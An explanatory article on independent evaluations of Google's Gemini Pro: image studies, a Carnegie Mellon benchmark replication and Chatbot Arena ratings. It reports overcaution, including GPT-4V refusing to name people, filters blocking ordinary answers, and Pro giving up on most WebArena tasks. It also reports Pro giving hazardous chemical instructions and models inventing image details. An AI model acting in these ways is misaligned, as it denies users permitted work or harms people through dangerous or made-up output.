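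MME asks two yes-or-no questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A model's score on a subtask is the percentage of questions it gets right plus the percentage of images for which it gets both questions right. The maximum is 200, and random guessing scores about 75 (50 + 25). The table shows five of the 14 subtasks and the total.

| Subtask | Gemini Pro | GPT-4V | Sphinx |
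|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 147.4 | 0.0 | 177.9 |
| Position of objects | 90.0 | 95.0 | 153.3 |
| Numerical calculation | 77.5 | 130.0 | 55.0 |
| Text translation | 145.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Code reasoning | 85.0 | 170.0 | 50.0 |
| Total, all 14 subtasks | 1933.4 | 1926.6 | 1870.2 |

Gemini came first by 6.8 points out of a possible 2,800, but only because GPT-4V refused to name real people and so scored zero on the celebrity subtask. Without that subtask, GPT-4V leads by about 141 points. If GPT-4V had guessed at random instead of refusing, it would have gained about 75 points and won overall. The total therefore reflects both the models' image understanding and their developers' restrictions on what they may discuss.

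The selected examples show other weaknesses. Gemini and GPT-4V both misidentified the person on the left-hand side of the basketball player Michael Jordan. GPT-4V learned what "left-hand" meant from two solved examples, but Gemini did not. When Fu and colleagues asked for five differences between two pictures that had only three, both models made up the rest. Gemini did better with three frames from a video of a room. No single frame showed everything, but Gemini combined them and correctly counted two round tables and three potted plants.

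In *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested video more thoroughly. They designed 232 cases by hand, covering text, code, images and video, and compared Gemini Pro with GPT-4 and six open-source models. They describe the interface inconsistently. The general description mentions a web demo, while the sections on images and video refer to the API's default settings.

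For video, they gave both models 16 evenly spaced still frames from each clip, with no sound. Following Chen's post, they tiled Gemini's frames into one large picture, with each frame 224 pixels wide. They wrote that GPT-4 received its frames separately, at 512 pixels, but at least one of its answers mentions "a grid of frames", so they may not have done this every time.

People then ranked the models' answers to each case, and Lu and colleagues turned the average rank into a score:

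score = (*n* − average rank) / (*n* − 1) × 100

where *n* is the number of models. A model that always comes first gets 100, and one that always comes last gets 0. On general image tasks, Gemini scored 87.71 and GPT-4 scored 94.52. On general video tasks, Gemini was ahead with 66.67 to GPT-4's 52.08, but VideoChat, an open-source model tuned on video, beat both with 78.13. Refusals mattered here too: GPT-4 often declined to answer questions about videos, and when it did answer, Lu and colleagues judged its understanding to be markedly better than Gemini's.

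Ranks also don't show how good the answers were, because a model can rank first of four with a wrong answer. On questions about cause and effect in videos, GPT-4 scored 50 and Gemini 44.33, and all the models did badly. In one clip, a woman brings in a birthday cake, which then falls to the floor, but none of the models detected the fall. When asked why the woman was amazed, Gemini answered that she didn't know how the candle had relit itself. In the launch video, Gemini had seemed to follow events from frame to frame easily.

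Lu and colleagues also found that users could fairly easily get Gemini Pro to give dangerous responses to images. In the text tests, Pro gave accurate instructions for making chemical compounds and often failed to recognise that a compound was hazardous, while GPT-4 warned about the hazard. These findings come from a limited number of cases and don't measure how much the answers would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

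### A third study and the problem of the interface

In *Gemini vs GPT-4V*, Qi, Fang and colleagues (2023) took nearly all their images and prompts, as well as GPT-4V's answers, from an earlier paper about GPT-4V. They presented the comparisons in 97 figures and ran no benchmark. They reworded some prompts when Gemini responded poorly, because the prompts had been designed for GPT-4V. They concluded that GPT-4V was slightly stronger overall. They found Gemini about equal at recognising ordinary objects and scenes, but weaker at reasoning about complex tables, at mathematics and at putting events in order.

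Some of that gap came from the product Qi and colleagues used. It accepted only one image at a time and didn't remember earlier ones, so they had to combine several pictures into one. They blamed this limit for Gemini's poor results on tasks such as navigating a computer screen step by step. They were probably using Bard, because the product replied with pictures and web links and took videos as YouTube addresses, while the API returned only text in December.

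Fu and colleagues found Gemini's answers concise and GPT-4V's detailed, while Qi and colleagues found the reverse. This may also be because one team tested the chatbot version of Pro and the other the API version.

### What hand-picked cases can establish

If a model correctly answers a question about a new picture, and a lucky guess is unlikely, that is good evidence that it can do the task at least some of the time. A wrong answer shows that the model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the ability, because the failure may be due more to the wording of the prompt. Fu and colleagues found that both Gemini and GPT-4V could give opposite answers to the same question when the wording changed.

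Selected cases can't show how often a model succeeds. Google picked successes for its video, while Fu and colleagues deliberately included hard examples to find the models' limits, and neither selection resembles what an ordinary user would ask. The studies' big advantage is that they include the failures alongside the successes, with the prompts, so readers can judge each case.

Even a random selection of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. Lu and colleagues' 232 cases cover four kinds of input and three properties (general ability, trustworthiness and causal reasoning), or about 19 cases per combination. A model that gets half of 19 yes-or-no questions right has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The paper's scores come from ranks, so this is only a rough guide, but Gemini's deficit of under 6 points on causal reasoning about video is probably too small to show a real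 difference.

Findings that recur with different pictures are more dependable. Fu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found that Pro was bad at locating objects, and on MME it scored only 15 points above guessing. All three groups also found it roughly level with GPT-4V or somewhat behind.

### The model in the video and the models people could use

TechCrunch complained that Google hadn't said which Gemini model appeared in the video, and thought it was more likely to be Ultra than Pro. Most people could use only Pro at the time. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* reported that, according to Bard's release notes, Pro took "text-based prompts", with other kinds of input "coming soon". Viewers who went straight to Bard therefore could not repeat any of the video's scenes with Pro, even using still pictures.

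If Qi and colleagues used Bard for the third study before Google began using Gemini Pro for images there, an older Google system may have interpreted their pictures.

Through the API, developers could send Pro still images with typed questions, much as Chen had. They could not try another feature previewed in Chen's post, in which Gemini was shown two balls of yarn and produced ideas and pictures of things to crochet. Chen wrote that this feature would not be ready in the first version.

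None of the three studies tested Ultra, so if that was the model in the video, they can't confirm or refute what Google showed. Pro's trouble with sequences of frames doesn't prove that Ultra had the same trouble. The studies also can't be used to check Google's own image benchmarks, where Ultra narrowly beat GPT-4V.

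## Carnegie Mellon's repeat of the language tests on Gemini Pro

From 13 December 2023, any developer could test Pro on public benchmark questions through the API and compare the results with Google's figures. Syeda Nahida Akter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, did so within days. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) came from neulab, a language research group at the university.

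The team gave the same prompts to four models: Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Mixtral, a model with public weights from the French company Mistral. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the closest comparison to Pro, while GPT-4 Turbo was larger and much more expensive. The team sent all its queries between 11 and 22 December, using software from the startup BerriAI that provides a common interface to different companies' models. It published its code and the models' outputs, so anyone can look up Pro's answer to a particular question.

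The study used ten datasets. One tests translation, and the table gives the scores on the other nine, in percent.

| Test | Content | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | Exam questions, direct answer | 65.22 | 67.75 | 80.48 | 68.81 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | The same, with written reasoning | 62.09 | 70.07 | 78.95 | 59.57 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning problems | 67.53 | 71.02 | 83.90 | 60.76 |
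| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 76.42 | 78.01 | 92.72 | 71.65 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 81.10 | 82.30 | 92.60 | 81.60 |
| ASDIV | Arithmetic word problems | 85.31 | 89.07 | 92.75 | 83.16 |
| MAWPS | Arithmetic word problems | 96.50 | 98.00 | 98.67 | 96.00 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 59.76 | 74.39 | 76.83 | 45.12 |
| ODEX | Python tasks that use code libraries | 39.86 | 52.62 | 45.79 | 40.55 |
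| WebArena | Tasks on working copies of websites | 7.12 | 8.87 | 14.90 | 1.39 |

Pro scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo in every row. neulab described its accuracy as "comparable but slightly inferior", which is fair for mathematics, where the GSM8K gap is 21 problems out of 1,319 and could easily be due to chance. The description understates the gap in code, where Pro solved 24 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems and trailed by almost 13 points on ODEX.

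### Google's figures beside the repeat

Google had published its own scores for Pro on four of these tests, and all four were higher.

| Test | Google's score | Carnegie Mellon's score | Gap in points | Difference in stated settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 71.8 | 65.22 | 6.6 | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.0 | 67.53 | 7.5 | None that accounts for the gap |
| HumanEval | 67.7 | 59.76 | 7.9 | None |
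| GSM8K | 86.5 | 76.42 | 10.1 | Google took the most common of 32 answers, Carnegie Mellon took one |

The settings account for at least part of the GSM8K gap. Choosing the most common of a model's 32 answers to a problem gives the right answer more often than relying on a single attempt, because correct solutions all end in the same number while mistakes tend to end in different ones. Google did not publish a single-answer score for Pro, so outsiders can't work out how much of the ten-point gap came from this voting.

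The Carnegie Mellon team did not explain the other three gaps, and The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* also called their origin unclear. Google may have tested a different model. As with Ultra, it marked Pro's HumanEval score as coming from a post-trained model but did not mark the scores for MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard or GSM8K, so those may come from the pre-trained Pro.

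That explanation doesn't work for HumanEval. Both teams tested a post-trained model on the same 164 problems without solved examples, yet Google's score corresponds to 111 problems solved and Carnegie Mellon's to 98. The difference could come from the wording of the instructions, randomness in the answers, an update to the model between the two tests, or the scoring script. Models often surround their code with explanations, which the script must strip out before running the program against HumanEval's tests. If it strips out too much or too little, a correct program fails.

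EvalPlus, a public leaderboard for models that write code, scored Pro at 63.4%, or 104 problems, almost exactly halfway between the other two scores. It uses greedy sampling, so its result has little randomness. When EvalPlus ran the same programs against a stricter set of tests, only 91 passed. The other 13 had passed the original tests but were wrong, and the gap between Google's score and Carnegie Mellon's is also 13 problems.

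### Whether Pro was better than GPT-3.5

Google had presented Pro as better than GPT-3.5, and the study contradicted this. A Google spokesperson responded that the company's own research showed Pro performing better (AIPressRoom, 2023, reposting a VentureBeat article about the study).

Google's table is weak evidence that Gemini Pro outperformed GPT-3.5. It lists GPT-3.5 at 48.1% on HumanEval and 57.1% on GSM8K, and neither figure has the mark Google used for scores it had collected itself through OpenAI's API. Carnegie Mellon tested the version of GPT-3.5 available in December and measured 74.39% on HumanEval and 78.01% on GSM8K. EvalPlus measured 76.8% on HumanEval for the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even Google's own HumanEval score for Pro, 67.7%, is below both outside scores for GPT-3.5, so the disagreement over Pro's score hardly affects the comparison. Google's table also has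 GPT-3.5 ahead on two other tests, by 34.1% to 32.6% on MATH and by 85.5% to 84.7% on HellaSwag.

The evidence on BIG-Bench Hard is more evenly matched because both teams tested both models. Google found Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 by 8.4 points (75.0 to 66.6), while Carnegie Mellon found it behind by 3.5 (67.53 to 71.02). Pro scored higher in Google's test than in Carnegie Mellon's, and GPT-3.5 scored lower. This suggests that the teams used different prompts or scoring, but the results could also fit if Google tested a pre-trained Pro and Carnegie Mellon tested a newer GPT-3.5.

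Google also found Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 on Natural2Code, its unpublished programming test, by 69.6% to 62.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo leads on the public coding tests. On one set of 399 short Python tasks, EvalPlus scored it at 82.5% and Pro at 72.9%. OpenAI's model may have seen more of the public problems in training, or Google's private problems may suit Gemini. HumanEval scores are also an uncertain guide to general ability. On EvalPlus's list, a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, built for code and with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 65.2% and beat Pro.

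### How much the prompt and the scoring matter

A second outside test made the MMLU gap look smaller. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models on the full exam with HELM, Stanford's open-source testing software. They gave Pro five solved examples, as Google and Carnegie Mellon had, and it scored 70.0%, which is 1.8 points below Google's figure and 4.8 above Carnegie Mellon's. The difference between the two independent results is equivalent to about 670 questions, even though both groups tested the same product in nominally the same format.

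The label "5-shot" doesn't specify how to word the instructions, how to lay out the options, or what counts as an answer. Mai and Liang had each model write its answer as text instead of comparing the probabilities of the four letters, because many companies' APIs no longer provided those probabilities. A model can therefore lose the point for a correct answer in the wrong form. Claude 3, a family of models from Anthropic, replied in whole sentences until Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

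Such choices can also change which model scores highest. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several implementations of MMLU and found that they gave the same models widely different scores and ranked them differently.

By late spring 2024, these were the published MMLU scores for a model called Gemini Pro:

| Tester | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, first version | Chain of thought, one answer | 60.6% |
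| Carnegie Mellon, revised version | Chain of thought, one answer | 62.09% |
| Carnegie Mellon, first version | 5-shot | 64.1% |
| Carnegie Mellon, revised version | 5-shot | 65.22% |
| Mai and Liang | 5-shot | 70.0% |
| Google | 5-shot | 71.8% |
| Google | 8 chains of thought, with threshold and fallback | 79.13% |

Written reasoning lowered Pro's score by about three points in Carnegie Mellon's tests but raised it by more than seven in Google's. The results differ because Google used its consensus method, which generates several chains of reasoning and discards them when they disagree. On these questions, a single chain from Pro apparently produced worse results than no reasoning.

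Eight of the 25 models in Mai and Liang's results were closed, and all eight scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with public weights, 13 scored higher than reported. Outsiders can usually run the same file the developer tested if the weights are public, but often cannot if the model is closed. Mai and Liang pointed out that OpenAI and Google had used private internal versions for their reports on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Pro's 1.8-point drop was the second smallest of the eight, so there is no sign that Google inflated this score more than its competitors did theirs.

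Google later made such checks easier. It ran all the Gemini tests for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) through the public API with default sampling settings, using single attempts unless otherwise stated, and the paper lists the exact model names.

### The letter D, long numbers and impossible tasks

The Carnegie Mellon team kept every output, so it could look for patterns in Pro's mistakes. On MMLU, Pro chose the last option, D, far too often, while the GPT models spread their answers more evenly. The team suggested that Google may not have tuned Pro much on multiple-choice questions.

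This bias may not lower the score much. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that picks D on every question it can't answer will get a quarter of them right, the same as by guessing at random. The bias lowers the score only when the model could otherwise have done better than chance, for example when it could narrow the answer down to A or B but still picks D. Testers can't tell from the outputs alone how often that happened. They could get a better estimate by asking each question several times with the options in a different order and counting how often the model picks the same letter even though the option beside it has changed.

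The team sorted the math problems by the number of digits in the answer. Pro's accuracy fell further than GPT-3.5 Turbo's as the answers got longer, but Pro did better on problems that needed the longest chains of reasoning. This suggests that Pro's weakness was more in calculating than in planning the solution. A user could work around that by giving the model a calculator, and a test without one would then underestimate what the model can do.

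The oddest failure was on WebArena, where a model has to complete tasks on websites, such as finding an order in an online shop, by choosing what to click and type. A few of the tasks are impossible, and the model should say so. When the prompt mentioned that a task might be impossible, Pro declared 80.6% of the tasks impossible, but only 4.4% were, so it wrongly gave up on at least 76% of all the tasks. Pro scored 7.12%, while a program that declared every task impossible would score 4.4%.

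That score is weak evidence of whether Pro could navigate a website, because one line in the prompt had a large effect on whether it tried. Testers who used only the prompt with that line and looked only at the final percentage could easily conclude that the model lacked the skill. The Carnegie Mellon team also noticed that Pro tended to take fewer steps and give shorter responses than the GPT models before it stopped.

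### What the filters did to the scores

Google's safety filters blocked some of Pro's answers, and the team scored missing answers as incorrect for every model.

On MMLU, the filters had a severe effect in one subject, human sexuality, where Pro answered only 28% of the questions and so could score at most 28%. These are ordinary exam questions, and the filter was presumably reacting to the vocabulary. The subject has 131 of the test's 14,042 questions, so the roughly 94 blocked answers could lower the overall score by at most 0.7 points, a small part of the 6.6-point gap to Google's figure.

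In translation, the filters decided the result. The team asked the models to translate sentences from English into 20 languages, using a dataset called FLORES, and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a human one. Most of Pro's answers were blocked in 12 of the 20 languages. neulab published averages for all 20 languages and for the 8 unblocked ones:

| | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral |
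|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 unblocked languages | 56.14 | 55.78 | 57.15 | 44.27 |
| All 20 languages | 22.83 | 43.12 | 51.63 | 33.45 |

If each language counts equally, the average for the 12 blocked languages follows from these two rows. For Pro it is

(20 × 22.83 − 8 × 56.14) / 12 ≈ 0.6

which means that almost nothing got through. The same sum gives 34.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. Had Pro merely matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in the blocked languages, its overall average would have been about 43 instead of 23. The filters turned a model that was level with its rival into one that looked half as good, and it fell behind Mixtral as well.

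Pro beat both GPT models in five of the eight unblocked languages, but its average across the eight was slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's. The paper gives averages of 53.31 for Pro and 54.00 for GPT-4 Turbo. Both are about three points lower than the figures in the repository, which also put GPT-4 Turbo ahead. GPT-4 Turbo had the higher average because its combined lead over Pro in the other three languages was 5.5 points larger than Pro's combined lead in the five.

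These eight languages are not a fair sample of the twenty. Both GPT models scored much lower in the blocked languages, so those were probably harder to translate into, and Pro's good results elsewhere don't show how it would have done in them. The study supports the claim that Pro translated well into some languages, but a ranking over all twenty is valid only as a ranking of the products customers received.

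That ranking may be the one that matters to a customer, who can't use a blocked translation however good it was. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do needs to turn the filters off, and Google allowed this only in part. Google Cloud's current developer guide, *Safety and content filters*, still distinguishes filters that customers can adjust from ones they can't, such as the filter for child sexual abuse material. The API now returns a code for why it rejected a prompt, which helps testers tell a block from a refusal, although one of the codes means only that the reason is unspecified.

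### The revised version and the reply from Google

The Carnegie Mellon team published the first version of its paper on 18 December and revised it before the end of the month. In the revision, Pro's scores rose by 1.1 points on 5-shot MMLU, 1.5 on MMLU with chains of thought, and 1.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. News reports such as The Decoder's used the first set of numbers, so they showed larger gaps to Google's figures than the final paper does.

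Mixtral's ranking changed more. In the first version, the team wrote that Pro "outperforms Mixtral on every task that we examined". Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, then pointed out that the team had used an unofficial version of Mixtral hosted by another company, and Mistral gave the team access to a better one. In the revised results, Mixtral beats Pro on 5-shot MMLU, SVAMP and ODEX, and on translation over all 20 languages. Although Mixtral's weights were public, the comparison depended on which version the team tested.

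Google's Gemini team also contacted the researchers after the first version, and they thanked the team for significant help in trying to reproduce Google's numbers. Even with that help, their scores were 6.6 to 7.9 points lower than Google's on the three tests where the settings don't explain the difference, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for those gaps.

The team acknowledged that its results describe the services as they stood in the second half of December 2023, and that these can change at any time. It also acknowledged that other prompts or settings, or sampling many answers per question as Google had done, might have produced quite different scores. The team argued that a consistent pattern over many tasks with standard prompts was still a reasonable sign of how well a model follows instructions in general. That argument is stronger for the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo,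 where the same model did better in all ten English-language results, than for the absolute scores, given how far Mai and Liang's MMLU result was from the team's. The team did not measure contamination, but it tried to limit the problem by including tests such as WebArena, whose solutions are not widely available online.

### What the API allowed and what it ruled out

Using only an API, the team put thousands of questions to Pro under fixed conditions and published every answer. They showed that Google's comparison with GPT-3.5 relied partly on outdated figures, and traced some low scores to filters or the prompt. The three image studies from the same weeks relied mostly on selected cases, so they could not do this as thoroughly.

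The team could not access Ultra through the API, so the study has no bearing on Google's headline results. The team also had only text outputs from Pro, which were not enough to settle the questions its results raised. To find out whether post-training had lowered Pro's MMLU score, it would have needed the pre-trained checkpoint. To check whether the training data for Pro or GPT-3.5 Turbo included HumanEval problems, it would have needed to search that data. The team could document Pro's preference for D but had to guess at the cause, which could be the examples Google used in tuning or something in how the model processes a list of options. A researcher with the weights could try to separate the two by retraining the model or by examining its activations as it processes the question.

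## Testing a service that changes

The Carnegie Mellon team warned that its results described Google's services as of late December 2023. About a month later, a chatbot running "Gemini Pro" ranked second on a popular leaderboard, where two other entries called Gemini Pro ranked ninth and twelfth.

### Several systems under one name

Bard and the API used differently tuned versions of Pro, and the products themselves also differed. Chat products usually have a system prompt, a set of instructions about tone, length and forbidden topics that the model reads before the user's question. Bard could also search the web and add the results to the text the model worked from. It could therefore answer a question about yesterday's news, while the API model, whose knowledge ended in April 2023, had to decline or guess.

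Google's publicity didn't always distinguish between these systems. When Hsiao announced the version of Pro tuned for Bard, she also said that Gemini Pro had beaten GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks, including MMLU. Google's MMLU score for Pro probably came from the pre-trained model, which Bard users never interacted with.

### How votes become a rating

The leaderboard belonged to Chatbot Arena, a free website run by LMSYS, a research group with close ties to the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. According to the organisers' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

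Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the organisers give each model a rating, on the scale that chess players use. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

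At first the organisers updated the ratings after every vote, as in chess. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that makes all the votes together most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The order of the votes no longer matters, because the method assumes that a model never changes. That assumption holds for a model whose weights the organisers can run themselves. But companies can change the models they host without notice, so LMSYS tried to request a fixed version where the company offered one.

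LMSYS, for example, had pooled all votes for OpenAI's GPT-4, although OpenAI had switched its API from the March 2023 version to the June version on 27 June. When the organisers separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57% of the time. Users might have preferred the older version, or the gap might have appeared because the visitors and their questions changed over the summer. OpenAI still offered the March version, so LMSYS put it back on the site to find out. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

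### Bard in second place

The organisers added Bard to their results on 25 January 2024, according to the file list on Hugging Face. The table combines the ranks from *ChatGPT finally has competition* (Tom's Guide) with the ratings from *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* (Synthedia). The last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Entry | Rank | Rating | Expected wins against Bard |
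|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 1249 | 55% |
| Bard (Gemini Pro) | 2 | 1215 | – |
| Gemini Pro (Dev API) | 9 | 1122 | 37% |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 1114 | 36% |

The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) cautioned that Bard's rating was based on about 3,000 votes, while some GPT-4 models had up to 30,000. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so Bard's exact rank could have shifted, but its 93-point lead over the better API entry was far too large to be due to chance. The two API entries were only 8 points apart.

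The obvious objection was that Bard had web access and its rivals didn't. Tom's Guide noted that the API version had no live internet connection. The organisers' model table, reproduced in gblazex's proposed correction, *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*, lists Bard's knowledge cutoff as "Online" and GPT-4 Turbo's as April 2023. A voter who asked about a recent event would naturally prefer the up-to-date answer. That answer could also reveal which model had written it, although the votes were supposed to be blind.

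Search alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though. If Bard and the API version were otherwise equally good, and Bard won every vote where a search helped, search would have needed to help on about 26% of questions for Bard to win 63% of the time. When LMSYS sorted 50,000 of its users' prompts by topic, its examples included role-play, story writing and programming advice, where recent news rarely matters.

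In late 2023, the organisers had already added online models from the search company Perplexity to see how much fresh information helped. The larger one, built on Meta's Llama 2, scored 1080, only 11 points above Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. This suggests that web access alone wouldn't have added anything like 93 points, though the evidence is weak because Perplexity's search and tuning differed from Google's.

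Bard's model had changed too. Jeff Dean announced that Bard was running a new version of Gemini Pro with the suffix "scale", but he didn't explain the suffix. The Decoder guessed that it might mean a larger model. Bard's chat tuning probably helped as well, since people were judging conversations and the Carnegie Mellon team had noticed that the API version tended to give short responses. To separate these causes, a tester would have needed Bard without search or the new model through the API, and the leaderboard had neither.

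In the leaderboard policy it published that March, LMSYS (2024) allowed models with public weights, models available through an API, and models "available as a service", such as Bard and GPT-4 with browsing. This is reasonable for a leaderboard that helps people choose a chatbot. But a single list still ranked products with search against models without it, so a reader who took the list as a ranking of language models would have overrated Gemini Pro.

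Vinyals, the Gemini co-lead, was pleased that the free version of Bard had ranked so high and suggested that Ultra might do better. He also called human evaluation "far superior" to academic tests, whose questions can leak into training data. Leaks matter less when visitors keep writing new questions, but the Bard result was hard to interpret because nobody outside Google could tell what the voters had been rating.

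The organisers' table identifies OpenAI's models by version, such as gpt-4-0613, but lists the two API entries as "gemini-pro" and "gemini-pro-dev-api", with no version number. It gives Google's MMLU score of 71.8% for both and no MMLU score for Bard.

### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena votes and found that some companies, including Google, had tested several unreleased versions of a model there under false names. From January to March 2025, Meta tested 27 such versions and Google tested 10, nearly all of them Gemini models. A company could then release the version that did best, and the other scores stayed private. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

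Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true rating plus luck, and the highest score usually belongs to a version that was lucky. If the standard error is σ, the best of 10 equal versions will score about 1.5σ too high on average, and the best of 50 about 2.25σ. With 3,000 votes per version, σ is about 6 points, so a company that tested 10 equal versions and picked the best would gain roughly 10 points on average through luck.

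Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures can't describe the same set-up, since more versions should give a larger gain. The organisers, who had by then renamed the site LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the estimate from luck alone, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

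Real differences between versions, which the organisers' figure leaves out, can be much bigger. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of one of Cohere's models, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. If a gap like that is real, a company that picks the higher scorer has found a version that Arena visitors do prefer, and its score isn't false, though it may be a poor guide to anything else. A rival with an equally good set of models but only one entry would still rank lower.

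The researchers also submitted the same model twice, under two names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company can exploit such random gaps by submitting many versions.

Google also had an advantage in data. Singh and colleagues estimated that it had received 19.2% of all the prompts on the site, while 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%. To test how much such data helped, they trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. On a set of 500 Arena questions, the share of wins against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the model had got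 better at the Arena's kind of question without becoming more knowledgeable. LMArena pointed out that another model had judged these answers, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on real votes.

The organisers denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In an earlier reply, they had stressed that they published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing because it didn't address companies choosing their highest-scoring version and not disclosing the rest.

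LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. That rule would have applied to Meta's 27 versions but not to Google's 10. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names any company and attributes the 27 versions to "one provider".

None of this shows that Google tested several versions of Bard before January 2024. The count of private versions covers only early 2025. The earliest hint that Singh and colleagues give for Google is from November 2024, when two experimental Gemini models reached first place a week apart. They thought this unlikely without parallel testing.

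### What can be repeated after a model is withdrawn

Google has since withdrawn the Gemini 1.0 models from its services. LMSYS could put an old version of GPT-4 back on its site to settle a question about that model's rating, but outsiders can't do the same with Gemini Pro and have only the answers that somebody saved.

Saved answers are still useful. Anyone can use the Carnegie Mellon team's published outputs to run Pro's HumanEval programs against stricter tests, or to check whether the team's script misread any of Pro's multiple-choice answers. The Arena's organisers committed to releasing 20% of their votes from time to time, with the prompts and answers. A researcher could give one of those prompts to a current model and ask people to compare its answer with the old one.

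People outside Google can no longer answer questions that require new output from Pro. They can't reorder MMLU's answer options to measure Pro's bias toward D, or rerun the website tasks without the line that led Pro to end them early. They also can't run tests on Pro that were created after 2023. If a saved set of answers contains no dangerous ones, Pro might still have given dangerous answers to questions nobody asked, and outsiders can no longer check.

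An old rating also becomes harder to interpret. The share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so later models faced different questions. Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of change with four imaginary models and two kinds of task, the second gradually replacing the first. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed, because the removed model's record came almost entirely from the old tasks. In practice, the organisers often removed models. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

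Mixtral, the Mistral model in the Carnegie Mellon study, came out in the same month as Gemini Pro, but Mistral released its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can copy and redistribute them, and Mistral can't take those copies back. A researcher with a copy can still put a new question to the December 2023 model, change one word and ask again, or retrain the model to see what else it can do.

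The Carnegie Mellon team's revised scores for Mixtral showed that public weights don't guarantee an identical result. A later tester also needs to know which file the team used, how it formatted the prompts and how it sampled the answers. The team can record those details for others to try again. With Pro, a later tester can't repeat the test without the model, even with a perfect record of the settings.

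Google meant Nano for jobs such as summarising, reading comprehension and completing text. Nano is easier to test repeatedly than Pro because its weights were stored on the user's own phone. An update in a data centre can't change the model between one question and the next, and a phone that receives no further updates should keep the same version. But Google supplied Nano as part of the phone's software and did not release the weights for research, so an ordinary owner could use the features built on the model but could not inspect or retrain it. Tests of Nano are also weak evidence of what the much larger Pro and Ultra could do.

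## Google's own tests for dangerous capabilities

Outsiders can no longer query Pro or Ultra, so most of the evidence on whether the models could have helped someone cause serious harm comes from tests run at the time, many of them by Google. In its updated technical report, Google summarised its own tests in a table of about 300 words, with one row each for offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google called the table an overview and promised more detail in a separate paper, which came out in March 2024.

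### What the tests were for

Google defined dangerous capabilities as ones that could enable large-scale harm. It described the tests as an "early warning system" that shows where it will need to invest in safety next. To give early warning, the tests must include some tasks that are too hard for current models. If one model solves none of these tasks and its successor solves a third of them, the developer has some time to prepare before a later model solves the rest. The warning therefore depends on how close a model came to succeeding, which is much more informative than the fact that it failed.

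Google classed these tests as assurance evaluations. A group outside the model's development team runs them, usually after a training run or at another milestone. The group keeps its test data from the developers and shares only general findings with them, so they can't tune a model to the test. This protects against one kind of bias, but the group still works for Google, which wants to release the model. Google also invited a few outside groups to test Ultra separately.

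### Cybersecurity

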